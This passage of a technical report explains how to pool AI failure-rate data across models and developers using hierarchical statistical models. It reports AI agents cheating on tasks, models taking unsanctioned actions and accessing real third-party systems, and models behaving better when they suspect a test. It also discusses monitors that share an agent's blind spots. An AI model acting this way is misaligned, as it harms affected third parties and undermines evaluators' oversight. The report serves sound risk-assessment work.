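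The 1/σ prior works here only because the analyst treats the three rates as exact, which rules out a spread of zero. If sampling error were included, the posterior would be improper, as Gelman warned. A proper hyperprior avoids this problem but changes the prediction. For example, a half-normal with scale 1 narrows it to between 0.5% and 62% when sampling error is still ignored.

Leaving out Mythos 5 has an even larger effect. With only the two newer models and the 1/σ prior, the 90% prediction interval runs from 2.3% to 4.5%. That is far too narrow, because sampling error now matters. If Anthropic had used 300 scenarios, the 95% interval for Mythos 5.2's rate alone would run from about 1.7% to 5.7%. The two models' results may also be similar by luck.

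Mythos 5 may no longer be a relevant predecessor. It is the oldest of the three models, and an analyst might expect developers to fix a fault this conspicuous, so the three are not really exchangeable. If Anthropic can show what it changed in training and why the change should last, a forecast close to 3% is reasonable. Without that explanation, dropping Mythos 5 because it scored badly would be the same mistake as dropping the worst pump from a reliability database.

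An analyst also cannot apply the 39% to another test. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran Mythos 5 on a hacking challenge with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). The two tests used different tasks and counted different events.

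### Models from different developers

A comparison between developers is most informative when one organisation gives every model the same test. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The four models with publicly available weights had rates between 16.6% and 44.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 had a rate of 50.9%.

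Gray Swan and Faisal together give rates for 12 of the 20 models. On the log-odds scale, those rates have a standard deviation of 1.69, almost the same as for Anthropic's three sandbox results. Repeating the earlier calculation with these rates gives a 90% prediction interval of 0.6% to 76% for another model. With an unlimited number of models and the same spread, the interval would still be 0.8% to 69%, so most of the uncertainty comes from real differences between models.

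Sampling error explains little of this spread. Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% has an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If that is a 95% interval, the rate's error variance is less than a tenth of the variance across the 12 models. Rates near 1% are less certain on this scale because they are based on very few instances of cheating.

Knowing a model's developer narrows the prediction considerably. The table uses the nine rates from developers with more than one rate each. This assumes that rates are spread equally widely around each developer's average.

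| Developer | Cheating rates | 90% prediction for another model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.8%, 1.1% | 0.1% to 9% |
| Anthropic | 4.1%, 4.1%, 14.1% | 0.7% to 38% |
| Google | 8.0%, 18.6%, 19.5%, 62.8% | 3% to 72% |

About 73% of the variation among these nine models lies between developers. If developers made no difference, a split this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. This supports using a statistical model with a term for each developer, so that a new AI model's estimate shrinks first towards its developer's average and then towards the industry's.

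This list of rates is incomplete, however, and news reports tend to mention the extremes. The models also differ in age. Google's worst score came from an older generation than its other three, and Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. Some of the apparently random variation among a developer's models may be improvement over time, in which case these ranges are too pessimistic for the next model. The ranges would be too optimistic after a major change in training.

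Capability is another known difference between models, but it is uncertain whether more capable models cheat more or less. NIST, the US standards agency, cites experiments in which more capable models generally cheated more on deliberately impossible versions of common benchmarks. In Gray Swan's test, however, some of the most capable models cheated least. An analyst who had added capability as a covariate using only the older experiments would have predicted the wrong order in Gray Swan's test.

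Failure rates also depend on the test as much as on the model. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1% in Gray Swan's results, but on a different benchmark, peralice found cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5. The odds for Opus 5.5 differ tenfold between the two tests, which is more than two models typically differ on the same test.

Definitions of failure differ too. The UK AISI counts going outside a task's scope or breaking an explicit rule as cheating, and it treats its automated monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. An analyst can pool results from several tests if the same AI models appear in more than one, because the analyst can then tell an easy test from a well-behaved AI. Hardy and colleagues point out that when two sets of results share no models or scaffolds, a hierarchical prior will still produce an estimate of the difference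 between them, but the data provide no support for it.

### Models that fail on the same tasks

Similar failure rates are a reason to pool models' data. But if the models also fail on the same tasks, a second model's results add little to the first's.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) measured this overlap across more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from three wrong answers. Models with the same developer or architecture had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

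*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured similarity with an adjustment for accuracy, since two very accurate models often agree just because both are right. It also found that models' mistakes became more similar as capability increased. Both papers mostly concern wrong answers to questions, so we would need separate evidence to know whether models also share the tendency to break out of a sandbox or deceive a user.

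Agent tests suggest that they may share some of it. In Kouremetis's baseline condition, every model but one cheated, and 37.1% of all passes involved cheating. Models searched for published solutions and read answer files from the test's infrastructure. Every model that attempts a task can use its loopholes, so part of the correlation comes from the test and would disappear if the loopholes were closed.

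The correlation limits how much evidence any number of models can provide. Suppose 20 models attempt the same tasks and the correlation between any two models' failures is 0.3. Under the formula for correlated records, the 20 models provide about as much information about the average rate as three independent models. As the number of models grows, the equivalent number of independent ones approaches 1/0.3, or about 3.3. A new set of tasks would add more information than a twenty-first model.

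The problem is easiest to miss when nobody has observed a failure. Five models that each pass the same 1,000 tasks have 5,000 clean results between them, but if a rare kind of request makes all five fail, the analyst has tested for it at most 1,000 times.

A faulty test can also cause several failures at once. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems. All four happened in evaluations built by one partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

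Those incidents are evidence about how Claude models behave when they wrongly believe they are in a simulation, but much weaker evidence about how often that situation arises elsewhere, because one faulty set-up produced all of them. The analyst should estimate the rate of faulty set-ups separately, as with earthquakes at nuclear plants.

Hardy and colleagues include a term for each task, which handles ordinary overlap. If the analyst cannot identify the shared causes, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a conservative alternative for conventional software. It derives confidence bounds for assessors who doubt that test results are independent, so they can see whether the doubt changes their conclusion.

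Correlated errors matter even more when one AI model monitors another. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 1% of tasks and the monitor misses 10% of harmful actions on average. Multiplying these rates gives one undetected harmful action per 1,000 tasks. But if the monitor shares this agent's blind spots and misses 40% of its harmful actions, the true rate is four per 1,000. Pooling the monitor's miss rate over many kinds of agent would hide the higher miss rate for this one.

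### Rockets, nuclear plants and conventional software

Other technologies are attractive sources of data because they have long records of serious failures. New launch vehicles are the closest to AI in some respects, because their developers also learn from early failures and change the design between attempts. But an AI model that handles millions of requests has no obvious equivalent of a launch. A first-flight failure rate of 10% or 28% can't be applied to AI until somebody decides what counts as a flight, and that decision would determine the estimated failure rate.

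A deeper difference, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), is that nuclear and aerospace analysts can usually specify in advance how a system might fail, whereas general-purpose AI operates in open-ended environments and can fail in ways that hide the error. The difference is one of degree, since industrial accident records also include many failures that analysts had not foreseen, but it is large enough to rule out borrowing a failure rate from nuclear or aerospace systems for AI.

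Conventional software resembles AI more closely in that every copy of a program contains the same faults, so a million installations don't provide a million independent tests of its design. For this reason, the conservative methods for replaced software also apply to AI, although the failure rates of a reactor's shutdown software don't.

Comparison with other technologies can also help an analyst check whether an assumed spread is reasonable. Rates of offsite power loss varied about tenfold between the 5th and 95th percentiles, and those of digital control equipment varied several thousandfold. AI models would vary about eightyfold if they had the spread from the 12 cheating rates. An analyst who assumed that AI models differ as little as grid connections would then pool them far too much.

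The cheating data could supply a hyperprior for rarer AI failures, whose spread across models nobody can estimate directly. Suppose the median model causes some serious failure once in 100,000 tasks and σ is 1.7. The average rate across models would then be about four times the median, and one new model in 20 would have a rate at least 16 times the median. The assumption that serious failure rates vary as much as cheating rates is weak, but it is better than using a default hyperprior. The analyst should repeat the calculation with a larger σ, because rare failures may depend on unusual faults that only a few models have.

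### Whether to pool

Developers already use one AI model's record as evidence about another, which is the practical case for pooling formally. When a developer argues in a system card that a new model resembles its predecessor, it pools their records without stating how much weight the older one gets. With a hierarchical model, the analyst must choose the group and the hyperprior openly, and a reviewer can then change them.

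Suppose new models from Google and OpenAI each complete 50 independent runs of Gray Swan's test without cheating. Without borrowing, the Jeffreys prior gives both an estimated cheating rate of 1.0%. Using the developer predictions as priors gives 2.4% for the Google model and 0.8% for the OpenAI model. Google's poor earlier scores more than double its estimate even after 50 clean runs, while OpenAI's good ones lower its estimate only slightly.

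Google could fairly object to having its new model's failure rate estimated partly from data on Gemini 3.8 Flash, especially if the training has changed. This is the strongest general argument against pooling AI models. Analysts know each model's age, capability and developer, and often something about its training, so they can rarely judge the models' rates exchangeable. There are too few developers to estimate the effects of all these differences, and the next change in training may have no precedent in the data.

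Whether the objection holds depends on how similar the new model's training is to its predecessors'. The developer can check this but outsiders usually can't, so the developer should have to justify using data from earlier models whenever that makes the new one look safer. It should state how confident it is that the new model is no worse than its predecessors, explain what changed, and show the estimate from the new model's own record beside the pooled one. A regulator needs less justification for treating earlier models' bad record as a warning, because the developer can respond by testing the new model more.

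For common failures such as cheating, partial pooling across one developer's recent models is reasonable if they all took the same test. Rates differ so much between developers that the average across them should have little influence on a model's estimate once the model has its own record. If no model has yet had a particular failure, neither the developer's other models nor those of other developers provide a rate to use. The analyst can still use the spread in rates of more common failures to show how much worse an untested model might be than its peers.

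## Collecting AI failure data and reporting a pooled estimate

To pool AI failure data, an analyst needs records from several developers that use the same definition of failure and give the number of failures and the exposure over which they were counted. None of the main sources provides all of this for failures in real use.

| Source | Common definition | Exposure | Several developers |
|---|---|---|---|
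| Public incident databases | Within one database | Missing | Yes |
| One developer's case reports | Within that developer | Missing | No |
| One organisation's tests of many models | Yes | Test runs only | Yes |
| One developer's internal monitoring | Within that developer | Known but private | No |

### Incident reports without exposure

The number of failures that reach the public depends on three quantities:

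published failures ≈ λ × t × q

Here λ is the failure rate, t is the exposure and q is the share of failures that somebody notices and publishes. A list of cases gives only the left-hand side, so two developers with 20 published failures each could have very different failure rates. Suppose one ran 10 million tasks and published half its failures, while the other ran 1 million tasks and published all of them. The first developer's rate is 4 per million and the second's is 20 per million.

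*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of events involving AI agents. A generative AI system took the action in 336 of them, and 81 of those (24%) involved real harm. This percentage depends mostly on who published what, so it is not a failure rate. Across the full registry, real harm occurred in 179 of 202 records of attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker, but in 5 of 285 vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the 24% to 40%.

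The share of records with real harm also rises from 8% for AI assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems. Records about the two kinds of system came from different mixes of sources, so this difference doesn't establish that autonomy is dangerous, although it may well be. The registry's 115 duplicate reports also can't be used to estimate how many events it missed. Ecologists use overlaps of this kind to estimate how many animals they haven't seen, but Kumar and colleagues point out that the registry's sources were not random samples.

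Published cases also reflect how open each developer is. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the evaluator METR, contains 44 cases of agents clearly acting against their users' intentions. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post, a difference that may only mean that Anthropic publishes more detail. METR took another 18 from its own tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 cheating solutions. Companies shared the remaining 2 privately.

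No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence. An analyst can't use the rule of three to get an upper limit on the rate from this, because an agent that succeeded would be missing from the catalogue. METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

OpenAI started publishing cases under its own rules in September 2026. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months, and the total reached 19 by mid-October. These reports help analysts identify precursors and draw event trees. But OpenAI decides which cases to publish, so six reports in six months is a rate of publication rather than a failure rate. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States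 would not cover such events.

Even one episode can be hard to count. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki, from an episode that OpenAI had not disclosed. Kumar and colleagues' rules would count this episode as one record. If exposure is measured in agent runs, however, the analyst needs the number of runs that posted and has to allow for those runs' shared cause.

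Databases also differ in what they count. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the two best known. The AI Incident Database counts alleged harms and near harms, while the OECD's monitor counts events in which AI led to harm and lists potential harms separately as hazards. Adding their totals would therefore mix harms with near harms.

The share of failures that becomes public also varies with the kind of failure and the company. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that slow harms such as dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a reportable event. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that incident databases rely on media coverage and so over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

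### Finding the exposure

Analysts sometimes use public data as a proxy for exposure. For self-driving cars, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses the autonomous miles recorded by California's motor vehicle department, a reasonable measure of how often a crash could have happened. For deepfakes, it uses the number of GitHub stars on deepfake software, a much looser guide to how often people use the software.

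*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use and concludes that use is growing substantially faster. That suggests incidents per use are falling, but the incident index mixes actual harms, thwarted misuse and lawsuits. The same trend could appear if journalists covered a shrinking share of incidents.

The companies themselves have better exposure data. AINews reports that an OpenAI monitoring system reviews tens of millions of runs by the company's internal coding agents. An assessor with access to such logs could divide the confirmed failures by the number of runs, then correct for failures that the monitor misses.

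Suppose a monitor finds 40 failures in 20 million runs, and catches 8 of 10 failures that testers planted. The estimated rate is 40 / (20 million × 0.8), or 2.5 per million. But with only ten planted failures, the 95% interval for the monitor's catch rate runs from 44% to 97%, so the failure rate could be from about 2.1 to 4.5 per million, even before accounting for random variation in the count of 40. OpenAI's monitor reportedly found every incident that staff had reported, but this doesn't show how well it catches incidents that staff didn't notice.

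Outside assessors are beginning to get the access needed to collect this data. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six METR staff members employee-like access. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, including METR. Assessors could use such access to publish failure counts and exposure under one definition of failure, without revealing individual runs. Jackson and colleagues call for tiered disclosure broadly like this, along with independent evaluation.

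*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the EU AI Act requires providers of AI with systemic risk to report serious incidents. This should increase the share of failures that regulators hear about, but to estimate a failure rate, regulators would also have to ask for the number of comparable runs.

### When models suspect a test

One organisation's tests of many models are the best public data for pooling, but a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in a share s of runs, then

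observed rate = s × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − s) × (rate when not suspicious)

The same formula applies in deployment, usually with a smaller s. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of runs when suspicious and 2% otherwise. If it is suspicious in 90% of test runs and 10% of real ones, its misbehavior rate is 0.29% in tests and 1.81% in deployment, more than six times as high. More test runs would make the estimate of the 0.29% rate more precise but would not bring it closer to the deployment rate.

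Data from older models may not correct this. In peralice's experiment, a prompt that mentioned a benchmark lowered Fable 5.2's cheating rate far more than its predecessor's. An analyst who knew only Fable 5.2's 7% rate with that prompt and corrected it by the predecessor's change in odds would estimate a rate of 8% without the prompt, but the actual rate was 34%.

The analyst has to estimate the gap between tests and deployment separately for each model version, for example from monitored real use. Discarding the runs in which the model's output mentions a possible test is not enough, because a model may detect a test without any sign of this in its output. Until someone has measured the gap, the report should call the result a failure rate under test.

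### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

AI evaluators already use partial pooling, though mostly across test questions and tasks. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute released HiBayES, a software package for partial-pooling models. In the paper *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) used it to analyse Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Their statistical model treats the log-odds of success in each domain as a draw from a common normal distribution.

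The estimated success rates were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. Averaging over all the questions would give about 78%, because most tested reasoning, but the hierarchical estimate of overall performance is midway between the two rates. Luettgau and colleagues also suggest basing priors on earlier models from the same family or developer, which is close to what a pooled failure rate requires.

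Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, examine a common mistake, which is to count repeated runs of one task as if they were new tasks. If an agent attempts each of M tasks N times, the variance of its average success rate is

[variance between tasks + (average variance between runs of the same task) / N] / M

In a simulated example, an agent attempts 20 tasks 20 times each and succeeds 48% of the time. The correct standard error is 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gives 0.025, which makes the result look almost three times as precise as it is. The 400 runs give about as much information as 46 independent ones. Even unlimited repeats of the same 20 tasks would lower the standard error only to 0.071.

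The mistake matters even more for rare failures. Suppose an agent always fails on 1% of tasks and never fails on the rest. A test with 20 randomly chosen tasks, each repeated 50 times, has an 82% chance of finding no failures. If it finds none, an analyst who treats the 1,000 runs as independent would report an upper limit of 0.3%, when the true rate is 1%.

NIST has also applied hierarchical models to 22 language models. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. A deployment failure rate concerns the wider set, so its uncertainty has to include the variation that comes from the choice of test tasks. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* describes hierarchical models as largely absent from AI evaluation, although they gave the most stable estimates of the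 four methods it compared on an agent benchmark.

Almost all of this work estimates ordinary success rates, and methods that work well for those can be far too imprecise for catastrophic failures. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) used ten attempts per task to predict how often a model would succeed 60 times in a row. Partial pooling cut the average error from 12.0 to 4.9 percentage points. But the remaining error is about as large as the difference between a system that fails once in 1,000 tasks, which has a 94.2% chance of 60 straight successes, and one that fails once in 10,000, which has a 99.4% chance.

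Rules for ending a test early have the same limitation. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once an estimate is precise enough. When the measured rate is below 1%, the software requires an interval one-fifth the usual width. The usual limit in the main experiments was five percentage points, so the stricter limit would be one point. Under a simple binomial model, a few hundred runs without a failure would meet that limit, but that is far too few to establish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

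*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, by Llewellyn and Gray, comes closer to estimating failure rates. It applies a hierarchical model to tests of how well AI models resist attacks, and groups similar prompts rather than treating them as independent. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain that data on actual harm are too scarce to validate risk models easily, and they use expert estimates instead.

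### Groups that share no tests

Suppose developer A's model fails 2% of the time on A's private test, and developer B's model fails 8% of the time on B's private test. The difference of 1.45 in log-odds could come from the models, the tests or both, and more runs of either developer's test on its own model would not help to separate these explanations.

A hierarchical model will still divide the difference between the two explanations. With normal priors, the share it assigns to the models is

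σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(test)]

The prior alone determines how much of the difference the analyst attributes to the models, as Hardy and colleagues warned. The share is half assuming that models and tests vary equally, and 90% assuming standard deviations of 1.5 for models and 0.5 for tests.

Some models therefore need results on both tests. In the data that Hardy and colleagues used, 9 of the 54 models had results on all nine benchmarks. Developers who want to pool private results could create this overlap by exchanging a few tests, or by letting an assessor run one developer's model on another's test.

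### Estimating rare outputs of one model

Two methods from 2026 estimate rare failure rates for a single model by making the failure more common, measuring how often it then occurs, and inferring the original rate from the result.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start with a model that safety training has made less likely to fail. They measure how that training changed the model's probabilities for each next word, then shift the probabilities in the opposite direction until failures are frequent. From about 1,000 labelled outputs, they estimate how quickly the failure rate changes with the size of the shift and extrapolate back to the safety-trained model. The method estimated rates as low as about 1 in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

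*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) instead alters a copy of the model's weights so that it fails more often. It then multiplies each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This technique, called importance sampling, can estimate probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on the smaller of the two models tested, the estimates could still be wrong by a factor of about 16.

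Both methods need access to a model's internal probabilities, and Yang and colleagues' method also needs its weights. The test models were small by current standards, and the failures were specific outputs in response to chosen prompts, such as an insecure line of code. The failure rate in deployment also depends on how often users create the situations in which the model fails. Still, these methods can estimate a failure rate for one model when ordinary testing would find no failures.

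### A model with three levels

A hierarchical model for AI failure rates can have three levels: developer, model family and version. Each version has its own failure rate. Versions vary around their family's average, families around their developer's average, and developers around an industry average. For version i of family j from developer k, with x failures in n tasks,

xᵢⱼₖ ~ Binomial(nᵢⱼₖ, pᵢⱼₖ)

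log[pᵢⱼₖ / (1 − pᵢⱼₖ)] = μ + aₖ + bⱼₖ + cᵢⱼₖ

aₖ ~ Normal(0, σ²(developer))

bⱼₖ ~ Normal(0, σ²(family))

cᵢⱼₖ ~ Normal(0, σ²(version))

Here μ is the industry average, and a, b and c are the differences due to developer, family and version. Each σ needs a hyperprior, and a half-normal with scale 1 is a reasonable start. If the data come from several tests, the analyst adds a term for each test. To apply the results to deployment, the analyst also needs a term for the gap between tests and real use, and this term must be allowed to differ between versions.

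Gray Swan's cheating rates give a rough idea of the spreads. A standard analysis of variance on the nine rates from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gives a σ(developer) of about 1.6 and a combined spread of about 1.0 for families and versions. But with only three developers, the 95% interval for σ(developer) runs from roughly 0.2 to 10. Separating the spread of families from that of versions is even harder, because only Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 can be compared. The 95% interval for σ(version) runs from 0.4 to 30.

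The next table assumes that families and versions contribute equally to the combined spread, at 0.7 each. It applies to failures rare enough that odds and rates are nearly the same.

| New system | Standard deviation of log-odds | 95th percentile of the failure rate divided by the 5th |
|---|---|---|
| New version in a well-measured family | 0.7 | 10 |
| New family from a well-measured developer | 1.0 | 26 |
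| Model from a new developer | 1.9 | 490 |

Data on a model's own family would therefore be far more useful than industry-wide data. Suppose a family's average failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and Reichherzer and colleagues' method puts a new version's rate at 1 in 100,000. Judging by the method's accuracy in their tests, that estimate is about as informative as two observed failures. It would get about half the weight, and the pooled estimate would be 3 in 100,000. This assumes both figures use the same definition of failure and the same mix of tasks.

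For failures as common as cheating, current data could inform the version level, through each model's own tests, and loosely inform the developer level. They provide very little information about the family level. For catastrophic failures, there are no usable data at any level.

### What an assessor should require

Suppose a developer reports a pooled failure rate for a new model that has completed 2,000 tasks without a failure, and the comparison group's data justify a gamma prior equivalent to 2 failures in 40,000 tasks. The table shows what the report should contain, with rates per 100,000 tasks.

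| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Comparison group | Five earlier versions from two developers |
| Left out | One earlier version, because it had different safeguards |
| Unpooled estimate (Jeffreys prior) | 25 |
| Pooled estimate | 4.8 |
| Effective sample size of the prior | 40,000 tasks, including 2 failures |
| Group's data at one-tenth weight, added to the Jeffreys prior | 12 |
| Omitted version restored | 17 |
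| Evidence that would end the pooling | Three failures in the next 10,000 tasks, or a change to the weights or safeguards |

Pooling makes this model look five times as safe as its own record does, so the assessor should focus on the group of systems being pooled. Including the omitted version widens the spread of failure rates so much that the prior becomes equivalent to half a failure in 1,000 tasks, which more than triples the estimate. The assessor should also ask which developers had no data to contribute, and should get the failure counts and exposures for every system, including the omitted one, to refit the statistical model.

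The effective sample size shows whether the prior or the data produced the result. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give a simulated example in which two AI models, A and B, score the same on two large tests, but B does better on a third test of 200 questions. A standard method can't separate the models. Their hierarchical model correctly finds that B is better, but its priors each carry as much weight as about 4,000 answers, and B's prior assumes a higher success rate. Swapping the two priors would make A look better by about one percentage point on the same data.

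The assessor can apply the FDA's sensitivity procedure to rival priors. If the developer needs to show a rate below 10 per 100,000, this model passes only when the developer's preferred group gets full weight. The assessor should then ask for more tests of the model itself before accepting the claim.

The developer should commit in advance to what evidence would end the pooling. Under the pooled estimate, the chance of three or more failures in the next 10,000 tasks would be only 2.4%. If exactly three occurred, continued pooling would give an estimate of 9.6 per 100,000, which still meets the limit, while the model's own record would give 29 per 100,000.
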